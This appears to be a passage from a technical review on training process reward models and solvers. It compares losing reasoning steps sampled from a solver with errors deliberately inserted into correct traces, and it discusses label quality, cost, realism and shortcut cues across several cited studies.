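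Creswell and Shanahan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as an evaluator to predict these labels, one partial proof at a time. Its score for a proof was the log-probability of the word "correct". The training used neither preference pairs nor DPO. With the evaluator guiding a beam search, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 88.1% on Proof Writer overall, and from 38.4% to 63.4% on its five-step problems. On science questions with distracting statements in the list, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 72.9%. The models that wrote the steps stayed the same, so the gains come from the evaluator. An evaluator trained only on the science questions did almost as well on Proof Writer (88.0%), which suggests that what it learned was not specific to one dataset.

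Creswell and Shanahan count a step as correct only if it is valid and lies on the shortest reference proof. A valid deduction that does not help reach the answer therefore counts as incorrect, and a random swap can easily produce one. The evaluator also did not learn from the training data to reject pointless repetition. One of the proofs it scored highest makes the same deduction three times in a row. Creswell and Shanahan explain that the reference proofs often repeat steps too, so the evaluator was trained on repetition labelled "correct".

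### Changed digits

The simplest way to alter a maths step is to replace its digits with random ones, which needs no language model. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) did this to every digit in a step, left all other characters alone, and dropped steps without digits. Their example turns "48/2 = 24 clips" into "32/4 = 19 clips". Mia's third step, 12 + 10 = 22, might become 47 + 31 = 80. The original step is the winner, the altered one is the loser, and both follow the same correct prefix.

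The only check was to redraw the digits until the step differed from the original. This is enough for most arithmetic. There are a million ways to fill the six digits of Mia's step, and the only other one that correctly adds the same two numbers is 10 + 12 = 22. But the errors are also easy to spot. Only one draw in 10,000 keeps both 12 and 10, so an evaluator could reject nearly all of these losers by noticing numbers that haven't appeared before, without doing any addition.

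Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, made errors that are harder to detect this way. They were training an evaluator to check whether a step follows from what comes before it, and they gave it three altered versions of each correct step. One example concerns Randy, who spends 10 dollars on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a 5-dollar ice cream. The correct first step is 5 × 4 = 20 dollars left after lunch. These are the altered versions, with equivalents for the third step of Mia's problem:

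| Alteration | Randy's problem | Mia's problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number on the left of the equation | 10 × 4 = 40 dollars left after lunch | 12 + 30 = 42 |
| A later step of the same solution | 20 + 10 = 30 dollars at first | 30 − 22 = 8 |
| A step from another problem | He eats 65 black cookies | He eats 65 black cookies |

In the first row, the multiplication is right and the 10 appears in the problem, but it is the price of lunch, so detecting the error requires identifying what the number refers to. The later step clearly shows that a step can be useful without being valid. In Mia's problem, 30 − 22 = 8 is correct subtraction and gives the right answer, but the 22 has not been calculated yet. An evaluator of utility should score this step very highly, but this training data trains the evaluator to reject it.

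The evaluator was DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. It therefore has no trace probabilities from which to calculate an implicit reward, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with a margin ranking loss instead of DPO. If s is the score of the correct step and s_i that of the i-th altered step, they give the loss as

loss = −Σ_i α_i (s − s_i − m_i)

where α_i is a weight and m_i is the desired gap. A margin loss normally drops to zero once the gap exceeds m_i. The printed formula has no such cut-off, and without one the m_i would have no effect on training.

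Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the errors more like those of a real solver. They used Llama 2 7B to generate ten candidate steps for each prefix and scored them with the partly trained evaluator. The candidate with the largest drop in score replaced the wrong-number example in a second round of training. Only the evaluator's score indicates that this step is wrong, so if the evaluator scores a correct but unusual step too low, the second round reinforces the mistake.

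At test time, the evaluator guided a search over steps. Compared with letting each solver write its single most likely trace, the search raised accuracy on GSM8K from 22.0% to 31.2% for Llama 2 7B and from 68.8% to 75.9% for ChatGPT. When Zhu and colleagues added the search to majority voting, the gains were smaller, from 28.1% to 32.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 81.3% to 83.5% for ChatGPT. The search made Llama 2 7B slightly worse on a coin-flip tracking task. These solvers are long out of date, but the results are direct evidence that an evaluator can learn something useful from rule-based errors.

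### Steps from a weaker model

Lahlou and colleagues also tried losers with more natural wording. They gave a weaker language model the correct prefix, asked for the next step and used its reply as the loser. This replaces the correct step rather than altering it, and produces a shared-prefix pair. Nobody has checked the pair's label, which rests on the assumption that a weak model's step is worse than the dataset's.

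An example from Lahlou and colleagues shows how this fails, because the winning and losing steps are both correct. In the problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The winning step is that she sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May. The losing step, from Llama-2-7B-chat, is that she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which is 24. Lahlou and colleagues recognised the risk and tried a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels, but it didn't improve the results. They then also randomised the digits in the weak model's steps, which made a large difference.

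Lahlou and colleagues trained only solvers, using DPO at β = 0.2. The correct steps came from the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, which yield 34,197 steps. With one rejected step for each correct step, each method could therefore produce at most 34,197 pairs. The accuracies reported here are for their main solver, Falcon2-11B. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and ARC contains science questions. All the weak-model steps have randomised digits.

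| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| Imitating the correct steps | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| DPO, changed digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| DPO, changed digits, three losers per step | 59.3 | 33.1 | 76.8 |
| DPO, steps from Gemma-2B | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
| DPO, steps from Llama-7B | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| DPO, one loser of each kind (digits and Llama-7B) | 56.6 | 32.7 | 77.5 |

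The crudest errors gave the best results in maths. Every DPO solver had first gone through the imitation stage, so the GSM8K gain from training on changed digits should be measured from the 55.4% scored after that stage, which makes it 3.5 points. The sampling error on that test is about 1.4 points. AQuA has only 254 test questions and a sampling error of about 3 points, so most of the differences on it could be due to chance.

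The results also call for caution because Lahlou and colleagues chose β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data by their effect on accuracy on the GSM8K test set itself, which favours the tuned methods. They tuned the alternatives to DPO in the same way, and DPO still scored higher. IPO, the squared-error alternative of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reached 56.4%, and two other variants reached 54.6% and 55.4%. Mistral-7B, a second starting model, also improved with every kind of losing trace.

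This shows that random digits contain enough information to improve a solver of that generation. Lahlou and colleagues never used the trained model's probabilities to rank anything, so their result doesn't show whether the model could tell a good trace from a bad one.

### Small errors written in by the solver

A language model can make subtler changes. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents RISE, a method in which the solver inserts errors into its own correct solutions. RISE is based on the idea that solvers often choose a sensible next step but make a mistake carrying it out. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in each of Qwen2-7B's wrong solutions to MATH problems, and about 75% were mistakes of this kind. A manual check of 50 classifications found 46 correct.

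The solver writes five solutions to each problem. One with the right answer and one with a wrong answer form an ordinary pair of whole traces. The solver then goes through the correct solution and receives, for each step, a prompt to introduce one of five kinds of error. Applied to Mia's last step, 30 − 22 = 8, they might give:

- a wrong calculation, 30 − 22 = 9
- a wrong substitution, 30 − 12 = 18
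- a missing term, 30 = 8
- terms in the wrong order, 22 − 30 = 8
- a wrong symbol, 30 + 22 = 8

The prompts usually tell the solver not to mention the error. An edit typically changes around ten tokens, and a filter on edit distance discards edits that change too much. The original step and the edited step form a preference pair with the same prefix, with the original as the winner. Xu and colleagues train on one of these pairs per problem for Qwen2 solvers and three for Llama 3.1 solvers, alongside the pair of whole traces. Training on nearly identical pairs can lower the winner's probability, so they add a term to DPO to counteract this.

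The filter checks that an edit is small, but there is no check that the edit introduces an error. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a number or symbol in a solution makes it wrong. They also don't check the original steps, because they reason that most steps in traces with correct answers are sound. That assumption is safer for GSM8K than for harder problems. If the original step contains a mistake, an edit could correct it, and the pair would then rank the incorrect step above the correct one.

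RISE trains solvers. The Qwen2-7B version used about 4,500 training samples, and the comparisons on that model separate the sources of its gain fairly well:

| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Imitating the winners, no losers | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| Sampled pairs of whole traces only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 88.4 | 59.9 |

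The two kinds of pair work about equally well, and using both works slightly better. But imitating the preferred traces accounts for 6.9 of the 7.7 points gained on MATH. The evidence for including rejected traces is stronger outside maths. On HumanEval, a programming test, imitation cut the solver's score from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%.

The gains were smaller for stronger solvers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 improved from 68.8% to 69.8% on MATH. With 5,496 pairs, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 74.4% to 75.1%. Sampled pairs alone gave 75.0%, so the edited pairs added only 0.1 percentage points.

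The type of error introduced seems to matter little for accuracy on MATH. A random mix gave 59.9%, sets dominated by one type gave between 58.6% and 59.0%, and a generic prompt to introduce an error of any type gave 59.7%. Adding more edited pairs per problem lowered the Qwen2-7B solver's accuracy. However, GPT-4o's count of the remaining errors suggests that training has an effect specific to the types of error introduced. After training with RISE, the solver made fewer errors of the types it was trained on, and it improved on substitutions and missing terms, where ordinary DPO did not. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, became more frequent under both methods.

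### Rule violations in a symbolic derivation

If a program writes the correct trace in formal logic, another program can prove that an altered step is wrong. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build training data for evaluators in this way:

1. Start from a target conclusion and work backwards through a pool of rule templates until only given facts remain. A symbolic prover checks that each step follows.
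2. Choose an intermediate step and introduce an error that suits the rule used there.
3. Add the false conclusion to the known facts and recompute all later steps.
4. Ask the prover whether the altered conclusion follows from the original prefix after all. If it does, discard the example.
5. Translate both derivations into English, using the same background story and the same sentence for each fact.

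In one example, exactly one of two statements about a fictional character named London is true: London grew up near the coast, or London learned to navigate by sound. The earlier steps show that the first statement is false, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. In the altered step, "exactly one" is taken to mean "both or neither", so the conclusion is that London did not. The translation prompt forbids words such as "mistake", "unsupported" and "assumes" in the text the evaluator reads, because they would reveal the label.

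The full dataset has 20,000 such examples with eleven types of error. Three confusions between logical connectives (reading "exactly one" as "both or neither" or as "at least one", and mixing up "and" with "or") make up 54% of them. When the error is in the structure of an argument, such as circular reasoning or a repeated step, the conclusion can still be true, so step 4 would reject good examples. For these errors, Chi and Wang instead check whether the reasoning step breaks the direction of a rule or the order of the argument. Repetition counts as an error in this dataset, unlike in the Proof Writer data.

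Chi and Wang trained process reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer "true" or "false" after each step. They used a pairwise ranking loss, not DPO. The main test was to choose among eight solutions to logic problems from seven datasets, with the lowest step score as the score of the whole trace:

| Selector | Llama candidates | Qwen candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained base model | 52.8 | 56.7 |
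| Best alternative evaluator | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| Trained on 20,000 symbolic examples | 59.1 | 61.5 |

With only 5,000 examples, the Llama evaluator scored 54.5, so the extra data helped. It is less clear whether the evaluator beats majority voting. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4 for voting on the Llama candidates, but the voting scores they list for the seven datasets average 60.9, which is higher than the evaluator's 59.1. On one dataset, voting scores higher than an oracle that gets credit whenever any candidate is correct, which is impossible, so the results contain at least one misprint. The Qwen results are consistent, and there the evaluator beats voting by 61.5 to 54.0.

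The evaluator also became a little better at judging mathematics, which its training data did not cover. Its average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. This is well below the 40.1 that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues obtained with rollout labels on maths traces.

Although a program made the errors, they are not trivial to find. On 100 of the altered traces, Gemini 3.1 identified the first error 82.5% of the time, GPT-5 57.5% and GPT-4o 16.0%. Some misses may be disagreements about what counts as an error, since a careful reader might accept a harmless repetition.

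The five studies differ in what they train as well as in how they make errors:

| Study | Model trained | Training method | After the altered step | Check that it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creswell and Shanahan | Evaluator | Labels on single partial traces | Nothing | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Evaluator | Margin ranking | Nothing | None for rule-based errors; the evaluator's own score for sampled steps |
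| Lahlou and colleagues | Solver | DPO | Nothing | Digits differ from the original |
| Xu and colleagues | Solver | DPO with a likelihood term | Nothing | None |
| Chi and Wang | Evaluator | Pairwise ranking | Recomputed steps | Prover or structural rules |

The evidence that perturbed traces work for DPO-trained evaluators is indirect, because none of the evaluators was trained with DPO and neither DPO study tested an evaluator.

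### What comes after the altered step

What follows an introduced error affects what DPO can learn from the trace. Suppose Mia's third step has been changed to 12 + 10 = 24. The trace can keep its original ending, 30 − 22 = 8, use the wrong total and end with 30 − 24 = 6, or stop after the error.

Let h be the shared prefix, w the correct step and e the altered one, and let c_w and c_e be their endings. Write ρ for a text's log-ratio. The shared steps cancel, and the margin splits into two parts:

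margin = β [ρ(w | h) − ρ(e | h)] + β [ρ(c_w | h, w) − ρ(c_e | h, e)]

If the trace stops at the altered step, only the first bracket remains. The training signal then comes entirely from the difference between 22 and 24, and the model can't use the final answer as a shortcut. But training never includes the steps that follow a mistake. When the model scores a finished trace that went wrong at step three, its scores for the remaining steps depend on generalisation from correct prefixes. This matters little for finding the first error, but more for methods that use the last prefix score or the lowest step score.

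With the old ending, both traces finish with the same words and the same answer. The second bracket still doesn't vanish, because the words follow different prefixes. The model can widen the margin by making 30 − 22 less probable after a total of 24, which is reasonable, since the 22 no longer follows from the earlier steps. It can't separate the traces by their answers, so it has to use either the false sum or the mismatch between 24 and 22. These losers resemble the flawed traces with correct answers that evaluators trained on answer labels tend to accept, so they could help correct that tendency. Preferring the correct trace also contradicts answer labels, which would score the two traces equally.

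Training on such pairs can harm a model that also has to solve problems. The subtraction 30 − 22 = 8 is correct, but the loss lowers its probability after the loser's prefix while raising it after the winner's. If the model doesn't distinguish the two contexts, it learns less from the winner's ending and may become less likely to write correct steps.

When the ending is recomputed, every step of the loser after the error follows from the wrong total, and the answer is wrong too, as in most naturally occurring failures. The pair then shows how an error carries through to the answer, but the evaluator can lower its loss by recognising that the answer 6 is wrong, without checking the third step. The second bracket rewards this shortcut just as much. Including both kinds of ending in the training data should make the shortcut less reliable, because some losers would then end in the right answer.

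Step-by-step labels must also cover ambiguous later steps such as 30 − 24 = 6, which ProcessBench leaves out. Chi and Wang label the altered step and everything after it as negative, so an evaluator trained on these labels learns to keep its score low from the error onwards. This labelling suits an evaluator meant to estimate whether the trace is still sound, but not one meant to judge each step on its own.

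A program can easily recompute the later steps of a logical derivation or a chain of sums. For ordinary written solutions, a language model would have to continue from the false step, and it might correct the mistake and go back to 22. The trace would then contain both an error and its correction, and would need a separate label.

Lahlou and colleagues ran the only relevant ablation. They gave the winner the rest of the correct solution and gave the loser the same ending after its altered digits. Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.3% to 57.0%, or about 17 problems. (The first figure is slightly below the 58.9% in their main experiment.) This is consistent with the concern about penalising correct steps. But accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 54.8%, when they made the same change to imitation training, which has no losers, so longer targets may explain part of the drop. The ablation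 also tested a solver rather than an evaluator. Chi and Wang did not test their evaluator without the recomputation, so it is still unclear which ending trains the best evaluator.

### When the error is harmless

A step altered to introduce an error may still be valid, in which case its label is wrong. It may also be invalid without affecting the answer, in which case the label is correct about validity but misleading about utility.

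Swapping terms can easily produce a loser that is still valid. The instruction that turns 30 − 22 into 22 − 30 also turns 12 + 10 = 22 into 10 + 12 = 22. Xu and colleagues' filter would let this through because it favours small edits. The weak model's sentence about Natalia has the same problem, even though it involved no edit. Such a pair trains the evaluator to prefer the original wording to another that is just as good. If this happens often, the evaluator will penalise solvers for writing differently from the dataset.

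For simple sums, a calculator can catch some of these cases by checking whether the two sides of the equation are equal. It would mark 12 + 10 = 24 as false and 10 + 12 = 22 as true. It would also mark 12 + 30 = 42 as true, although that is a wrong step in Mia's problem, so discarding every true equation would remove some of the most instructive losers.

An invalid step can leave the answer unchanged because later steps don't use it, as when the trace keeps its old ending, or because a second mistake cancels the first. The answer can also stay the same in a trace with recomputed steps. One of Chi and Wang's examples concerns a baker called Monkey Buns. The correct derivation first shows that he makes pastries shaped like animals. It then applies a rule which implies, given the other facts, that he makes such pastries if and only if baking brings him joy, and concludes that baking brings him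 joy. The altered trace leaves out the fact about the pastries but draws the same conclusion. The next two steps and the final answer, which is correct, are the same in both traces.

The missing fact also follows from the given facts and the steps already in the altered trace. A strict marker would still object that the trace never states it, as the ProcessBench annotators did with missing justifications, while a more lenient marker would call the omission a skipped line. In training, the last two steps receive positive labels in the correct trace and negative labels in the altered one, although the two arguments differ only by the omitted line.

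Rollouts can't settle such cases if the evaluator is meant to judge validity, because solvers usually succeed from the altered prefix even though the argument is incomplete. If the evaluator is meant to measure utility, rollouts are the right check, and a pair should be discarded if solvers succeed equally often from both prefixes.

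## Choosing between sampling and perturbing

Losing traces can come from a solver's own mistakes or from mistakes inserted into its correct traces. The choice affects how certain the labels are, how closely the losing traces resemble real mistakes, what surface cues could identify them, which kinds of error they cover and what resources they take to produce. A literature search found no experiment that compares the two by training the same evaluator with DPO on each, with everything else fixed. The available evidence comes from work on solvers and on critics that write their verdicts in words, and much of it involves code.

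### What the labels are worth and what they cost

The main argument for perturbing is that it establishes in advance which step in each pair is better, as long as the original step was correct and the edit made it wrong. With sampled steps, the order has to be estimated from rollouts, and an estimate based on only a few can easily rank the steps the wrong way round.

This advantage shrinks on harder problems, where more traces with correct answers contain mistakes. If the original trace already went wrong at its second step, an edit to the fourth step still makes it worse, but the preferred trace in the pair is also unsound. Labelling the fourth step as the first error is then incorrect.

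Perturbing also requires generating much less text when the aim is to label individual steps. Mia's problem has a four-step solution. Suppose we sample four candidates at each step and run eight rollouts from each candidate. That gives 16 candidate steps and 16 × 8 = 128 rollouts. If the fourth step states the answer, its 32 rollouts are unnecessary. The other 96 each have one to three steps left to write, for a total of 192 steps. Including the candidates, sampling produces 208 steps of text. Editing each step once produces four, though the edits also need checking.

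Sampling may also fail to produce a loser. If the solver gets a step wrong 2% of the time, the chance that four candidates include a mistake is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. The 128 completions then yield about 0.3 pairs with a real mistake, so each pair takes over 400 completions. Skipping the rollouts whenever all four candidates agree removes most of this waste. Drawing more samples to find rarer mistakes may not help, at least when training solvers. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem, more problems produced pairs but the trained solver got worse. They suggest that the added problems were mostly ones the solver nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

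Two things narrow the gap in cost between sampling and perturbing. Labelling whole traces by their answers requires no rollouts, although the labels don't locate the error. Checking edits can also be expensive. A calculator costs almost nothing and a second model doubles the four calls to eight, but the mathematicians who graded Hard2Verify needed about a quarter of an hour per step. At that pace, checking four edits to an olympiad solution would take an hour of expert time, which could easily cost more than the rollouts.

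### Whether injected errors resemble real ones

The main argument for sampling is that sampled losers are mistakes a solver really makes. Perturbed losers might work just as well if the injected errors were similar enough to real ones, but an experiment from December 2025 suggests that this similarity is hard to achieve. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach solvers to notice and repair their own mistakes partway through a trace. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2). The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which at least one empty cell always has only one possible number.

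Each model had two versions. The plain version was trained only on correct traces. For the other version, 20% of the traces contained one to four injected errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training loss covered the sentence and the correction but skipped the error, so that the model would learn to respond to mistakes without learning to make them.

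For multiplication, Wu and colleagues studied the errors that plain models make before designing the ones to inject. Half of the errors injected into addition steps were wrong carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. To check how well these covered the real errors, they took 100 traces in which a plain model had miscalculated, drew 10,000 errors from the injector at the point of the mistake in each, and looked for an exact match. They found one for about 95% of Qwen's errors, 99% of Gemma's and 96% of Llama's.

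Even so, the training hardly improved the solvers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5%. On Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut traces off just after their first error, let the trained model continue, and counted how often it wrote the sentence that admits a mistake:

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Plain model's own errors recognised |
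| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The other combinations also fell steeply. Qwen's multiplication is only an apparent exception, because the share of errors Qwen went on to correct dropped from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of its failures, it wrote the same wrong step again. Sampling at a higher temperature made little difference.

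Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so the drop from 94% to 8% in Sudoku could partly reflect errors that the injector never produced. Gemma's multiplication result is clearer for this reason. The coverage test is also lenient because it requires only one match in 10,000 draws, so an error that the injector produces three times in 10,000 on average would pass 95% of the time. By a stricter measure, the injector gave the exact error a probability above 15% in 70% of Qwen's traces but only 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also kept far more of its ability to recognise errors, which fits the idea that a closer match helps, but Qwen is a specialised maths model and may just be better at checking arithmetic.

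Wu and colleagues conclude that real errors, unlike injected ones, depend on their context. An injector can put a wrong carry into any suitable sum, including many the solver would have got right, whereas the solver's own wrong carries occur in sums that are difficult for it. A model that checks a step by redoing it may therefore repeat the solver's mistake and find nothing wrong. This can't be the full explanation if checking is much easier than solving, so they included Sudoku, where a reader can test a move against the rules without having to find it, and the drop was just as large.

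The study is about self-correction by solvers, but recognising a wrong step is close to what an evaluator does. The result applies most directly to evaluators that start from the solver whose traces they will judge, as the V-STaR verifier did. An evaluator built from another model may not make the same mistakes. Ranking is also easier than the task in the study. A model that gives the admission a probability of 10% after the solver's own errors and 0.1% after correct steps separates the two well, but it would almost never write the admission when choosing the most likely text. Wu and colleagues did not count false alarms, so their recognition rates don't measure how well the models tell right steps from wrong ones. They also trained on single traces, without preference pairs or DPO.

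One response is to make the injected errors more natural. In Wu and colleagues' early attempts to get realistic errors from a language model, the errors were often implausible or labelled as mistakes in the text. For code, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model on programmers' real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn the fixed file back into the buggy one. The Step-DPO pairs of Lai and colleagues could serve the same purpose in mathematics, with the correct step as the input and the solver's own wrong step as the output.

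Another response is to avoid asking for errors. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had coding agents add features to existing programs and kept the cases where the agents accidentally broke the tests. Agents trained to repair these bugs did 2% better than agents trained on other bug collections, with 1,200 examples instead of 3,000. This result is about solvers rather than evaluators, and the method is close to sampling, since the agent makes the mistake on its own and the tests supply the label.

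### Critics trained on inserted errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of an evaluator trained largely on inserted errors. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. It paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each programmer then ranked several critiques of the altered code, so the preferences were between critiques rather than traces. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

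McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on held-out inserted bugs and on natural bugs that people had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than human reviewers did. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time when compared with human critiques, and equally often when compared with ChatGPT's. Training mostly on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, but unevenly. The version that used reinforcement learning alone, without a search for the best critique, improved less on natural bugs than on inserted ones. They report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

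McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without inserted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as judged by GPT-4 rather than a person. They suspect that the labels were noisier, because raters agreed less about critiques when there was no known bug to look for. This result supports perturbing, but the comparison was uneven because much of the unaltered code had no serious bug, which left the critics with far fewer mistakes to learn from. Using code with confirmed natural bugs would have been fairer.

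A later study of mathematical critics points the other way. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques for its own training in three ways, using the same set of problems and solutions. In one, it criticised solutions sampled from several solvers without help. In another, it criticised sampled solutions with a correct reference solution in front of it. In the third, it inserted errors into correct solutions and criticised the result. They measured how often the correction in a critique reached the right answer, and how well the critic located the first error (an F1 score):

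| Source of training critiques | Correction accuracy | First-error F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Sampled solutions, no reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Sampled solutions, with reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |
| Inserted errors | 49.0 | Unstable |

The critic trained on inserted errors got worse as the data grew and ended up performing worse than the untrained model. Tang and colleagues found the inserted errors "simplistic and repetitive", mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of sampling and perturbing, but the critiques were also produced differently, and the method was ordinary supervised training on single examples rather than preference pairs. Correction accuracy also depends partly on how well the critic can solve the problem itself.

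The two studies may disagree because of who wrote the errors. Programmers trying to fool a critic produced varied and difficult bugs, while a language model asked for errors kept producing the same easy ones. If so, the effort that goes into an error matters more than whether it was inserted, and more effort means a smaller saving over rollouts.

The range of errors is a separate problem from their difficulty. An edit can easily change a number or reverse an implication, but a solver that misreads a problem or picks a method that won't work usually goes wrong over many steps, none of which is a corrupted version of a correct step. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors in open-ended reasoning. Xu and colleagues' edited pairs target slips within a step, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solver got 4 of 30 problems right on AIME 2024, a competition test, both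 before and after training. Xu and colleagues explain that failures on such problems are not slips, but the result is only suggestive because the test has so few problems.

Sampling captures the solver's errors in proportion to how often it makes them. This suits an evaluator for that solver, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 steps will rarely appear in the data, however serious it is. An editor that perturbs traces can insert such an error as often as needed. Sampled data also go out of date when the solver improves, whereas an inserted error such as 12 + 10 = 24 is wrong regardless of the solver.

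### Detecting the edit instead of the error

An evaluator trained only on edited losers might learn to recognise editing. Imagine that the model that edits Mia's third step always writes "dollars" after the total, and that the solver never does. One evaluator learns to check the addition, and another learns to look for the word. They would respond to four versions of the step as follows:

| Third step | Author | Checks the addition | Looks for "dollars" |
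| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 10 = 22 | Solver | Accepts | Accepts |
| 12 + 10 = 24 dollars | Editor | Rejects | Rejects |
| 10 + 12 = 22 dollars | Editor | Accepts | Rejects |
| 12 + 10 = 21 | Solver | Rejects | Accepts |

The training pairs contain only the first two versions, so both evaluators reach the same low loss. They also score equally well on any number of held-out pairs from the same editor. Their scores differ only on the last two versions, and of these the last is what matters in practice, because evaluators have to judge traces that nobody has edited.

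Real cues are less obvious than this. *BuggyMLE* (2026) injects bugs into machine-learning code, and many of them come with a comment that gives a plausible reason for the faulty line (46.9% in the tasks that involve text). An evaluator could learn to distrust such comments. A more general cue is improbability. After "12 + 10 =", a competent solver might give 22 a probability of 99% and 24 only 0.1%, so changing 22 to 24 replaces a likely token with a very unlikely one. DPO could then teach the evaluator to lower its score wherever the text is surprising. This works on most edits but fails on the solver's own mistakes, which were probable enough for the solver to write.

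The most direct control is to have the same editor rewrite correct steps in the winners without changing their meaning, such as turning 12 + 10 = 22 into 10 + 12 = 22. A calculator or a second model then confirms that the rewritten steps are still correct. An evaluator that detects errors should score the original and rewritten steps about equally. If it consistently prefers the original, it is responding to the editing.

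Harmless edits can also go into the training data. If the editor rewrites both the winner and the loser, its general style no longer distinguishes them. Its harmless rewordings may still differ in style from the errors it inserts, so the test should include edits by another model. Training an evaluator to ignore harmless changes might also make it miss a few more real errors. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a parallel case in code repair, though its models are solvers rather than evaluators. Every program in the original training data contained an injected bug. With 1,055 bug-free programs added to 5,274 buggy ones, models of two sizes left correct code alone in 73.7% and 71.8% of cases, more than any other model of their size. But their success rates on buggy code were lower than those of models trained without the bug-free programs, at 50.6% compared with 55.1% for the smaller size and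 61.3% compared with 63.9% for the larger.

A second control is to test the evaluator on errors that the solver made unaided, preferably matched to the injected errors by type and position. Wu and colleagues did this by cutting off traces from both sources at the first error. A lower score on natural errors could mean only that they are harder to detect, so this test alone can't show that the evaluator relies on a surface cue. The test is much more informative when combined with harmless edits, because an evaluator that rejects correct edited steps and accepts the solver's own mistakes is behaving like the second evaluator in the table.

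One can also train a separate classifier to detect edited text. McAleese and colleagues found that small models struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code, so the edits probably left no crude cue. Larger models did steadily better, but all the altered code contained bugs, and larger models may simply be better at finding bugs than at detecting a subtle cue. Comparing harmless edits with untouched text would avoid this ambiguity. Human judges are a weaker check. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones, but a language model may detect patterns in token probabilities that people can't see.

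Sampled losers also have cues, such as greater length, repeated restarts or an implausible final answer. Unlike editing marks, these cues can remain useful after training, because a solver whose wrong traces ramble in training will probably ramble when it goes wrong later. An evaluator that relies on rambling will therefore still choose fairly well among that solver's traces. The shortcut fails when the evaluator meets a different solver, or when reinforcement learning trains the solver to write wrong answers more concisely.

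### Mixing the two

A mixed data set can use each construction where it is strongest. Xu and colleagues' solvers did slightly better with sampled and edited pairs together than with either kind alone. McAleese and colleagues mixed unaltered code with code that had bugs inserted. They say the large majority of their data was altered, but their published token counts imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. Zhu and colleagues instead used the two kinds of error in sequence, starting with errors generated by rules.

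The labels in such a mixture can combine into a consistent ranking. Pairs labelled by their answers rank a trace that reaches 8 through a false step above one that answers 18. Pairs made by editing rank a sound trace above a copy that contains a false step but still ends in 8. Together, the pairs put sound traces first, flawed traces with the right answer second, and traces with the wrong answer last. This order is sensible for an evaluator meant to judge both validity and answers, but not for one meant to judge pure utility.

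When edited losers are mixed with sampled ones, the evaluator can still use signs of editing to identify the edited losers. Even if only one loser in ten is edited, every step that shows signs of editing is a loser, so those signs perfectly predict a bad step wherever they appear. The sampled losers force the evaluator to learn something else as well, but the signs of editing become uninformative only if the winners include harmless edits.

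The best way to choose the proportions of sampled and edited pairs is to test the evaluator on errors that the solver made unaided. Validation pairs from the editor would favour a mixture with more edits, even if the evaluator had not learned to find mistakes. With a limited budget, a reasonable plan is to train first on edited pairs, which are easier to produce, and then use the evaluator to score new traces. Rollouts or expert time can then go to the traces that it rates highly but that end in the wrong answer, because these contain mistakes that the evaluator did not learn to find from the edited pairs.

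| Situation | Construction that fits | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
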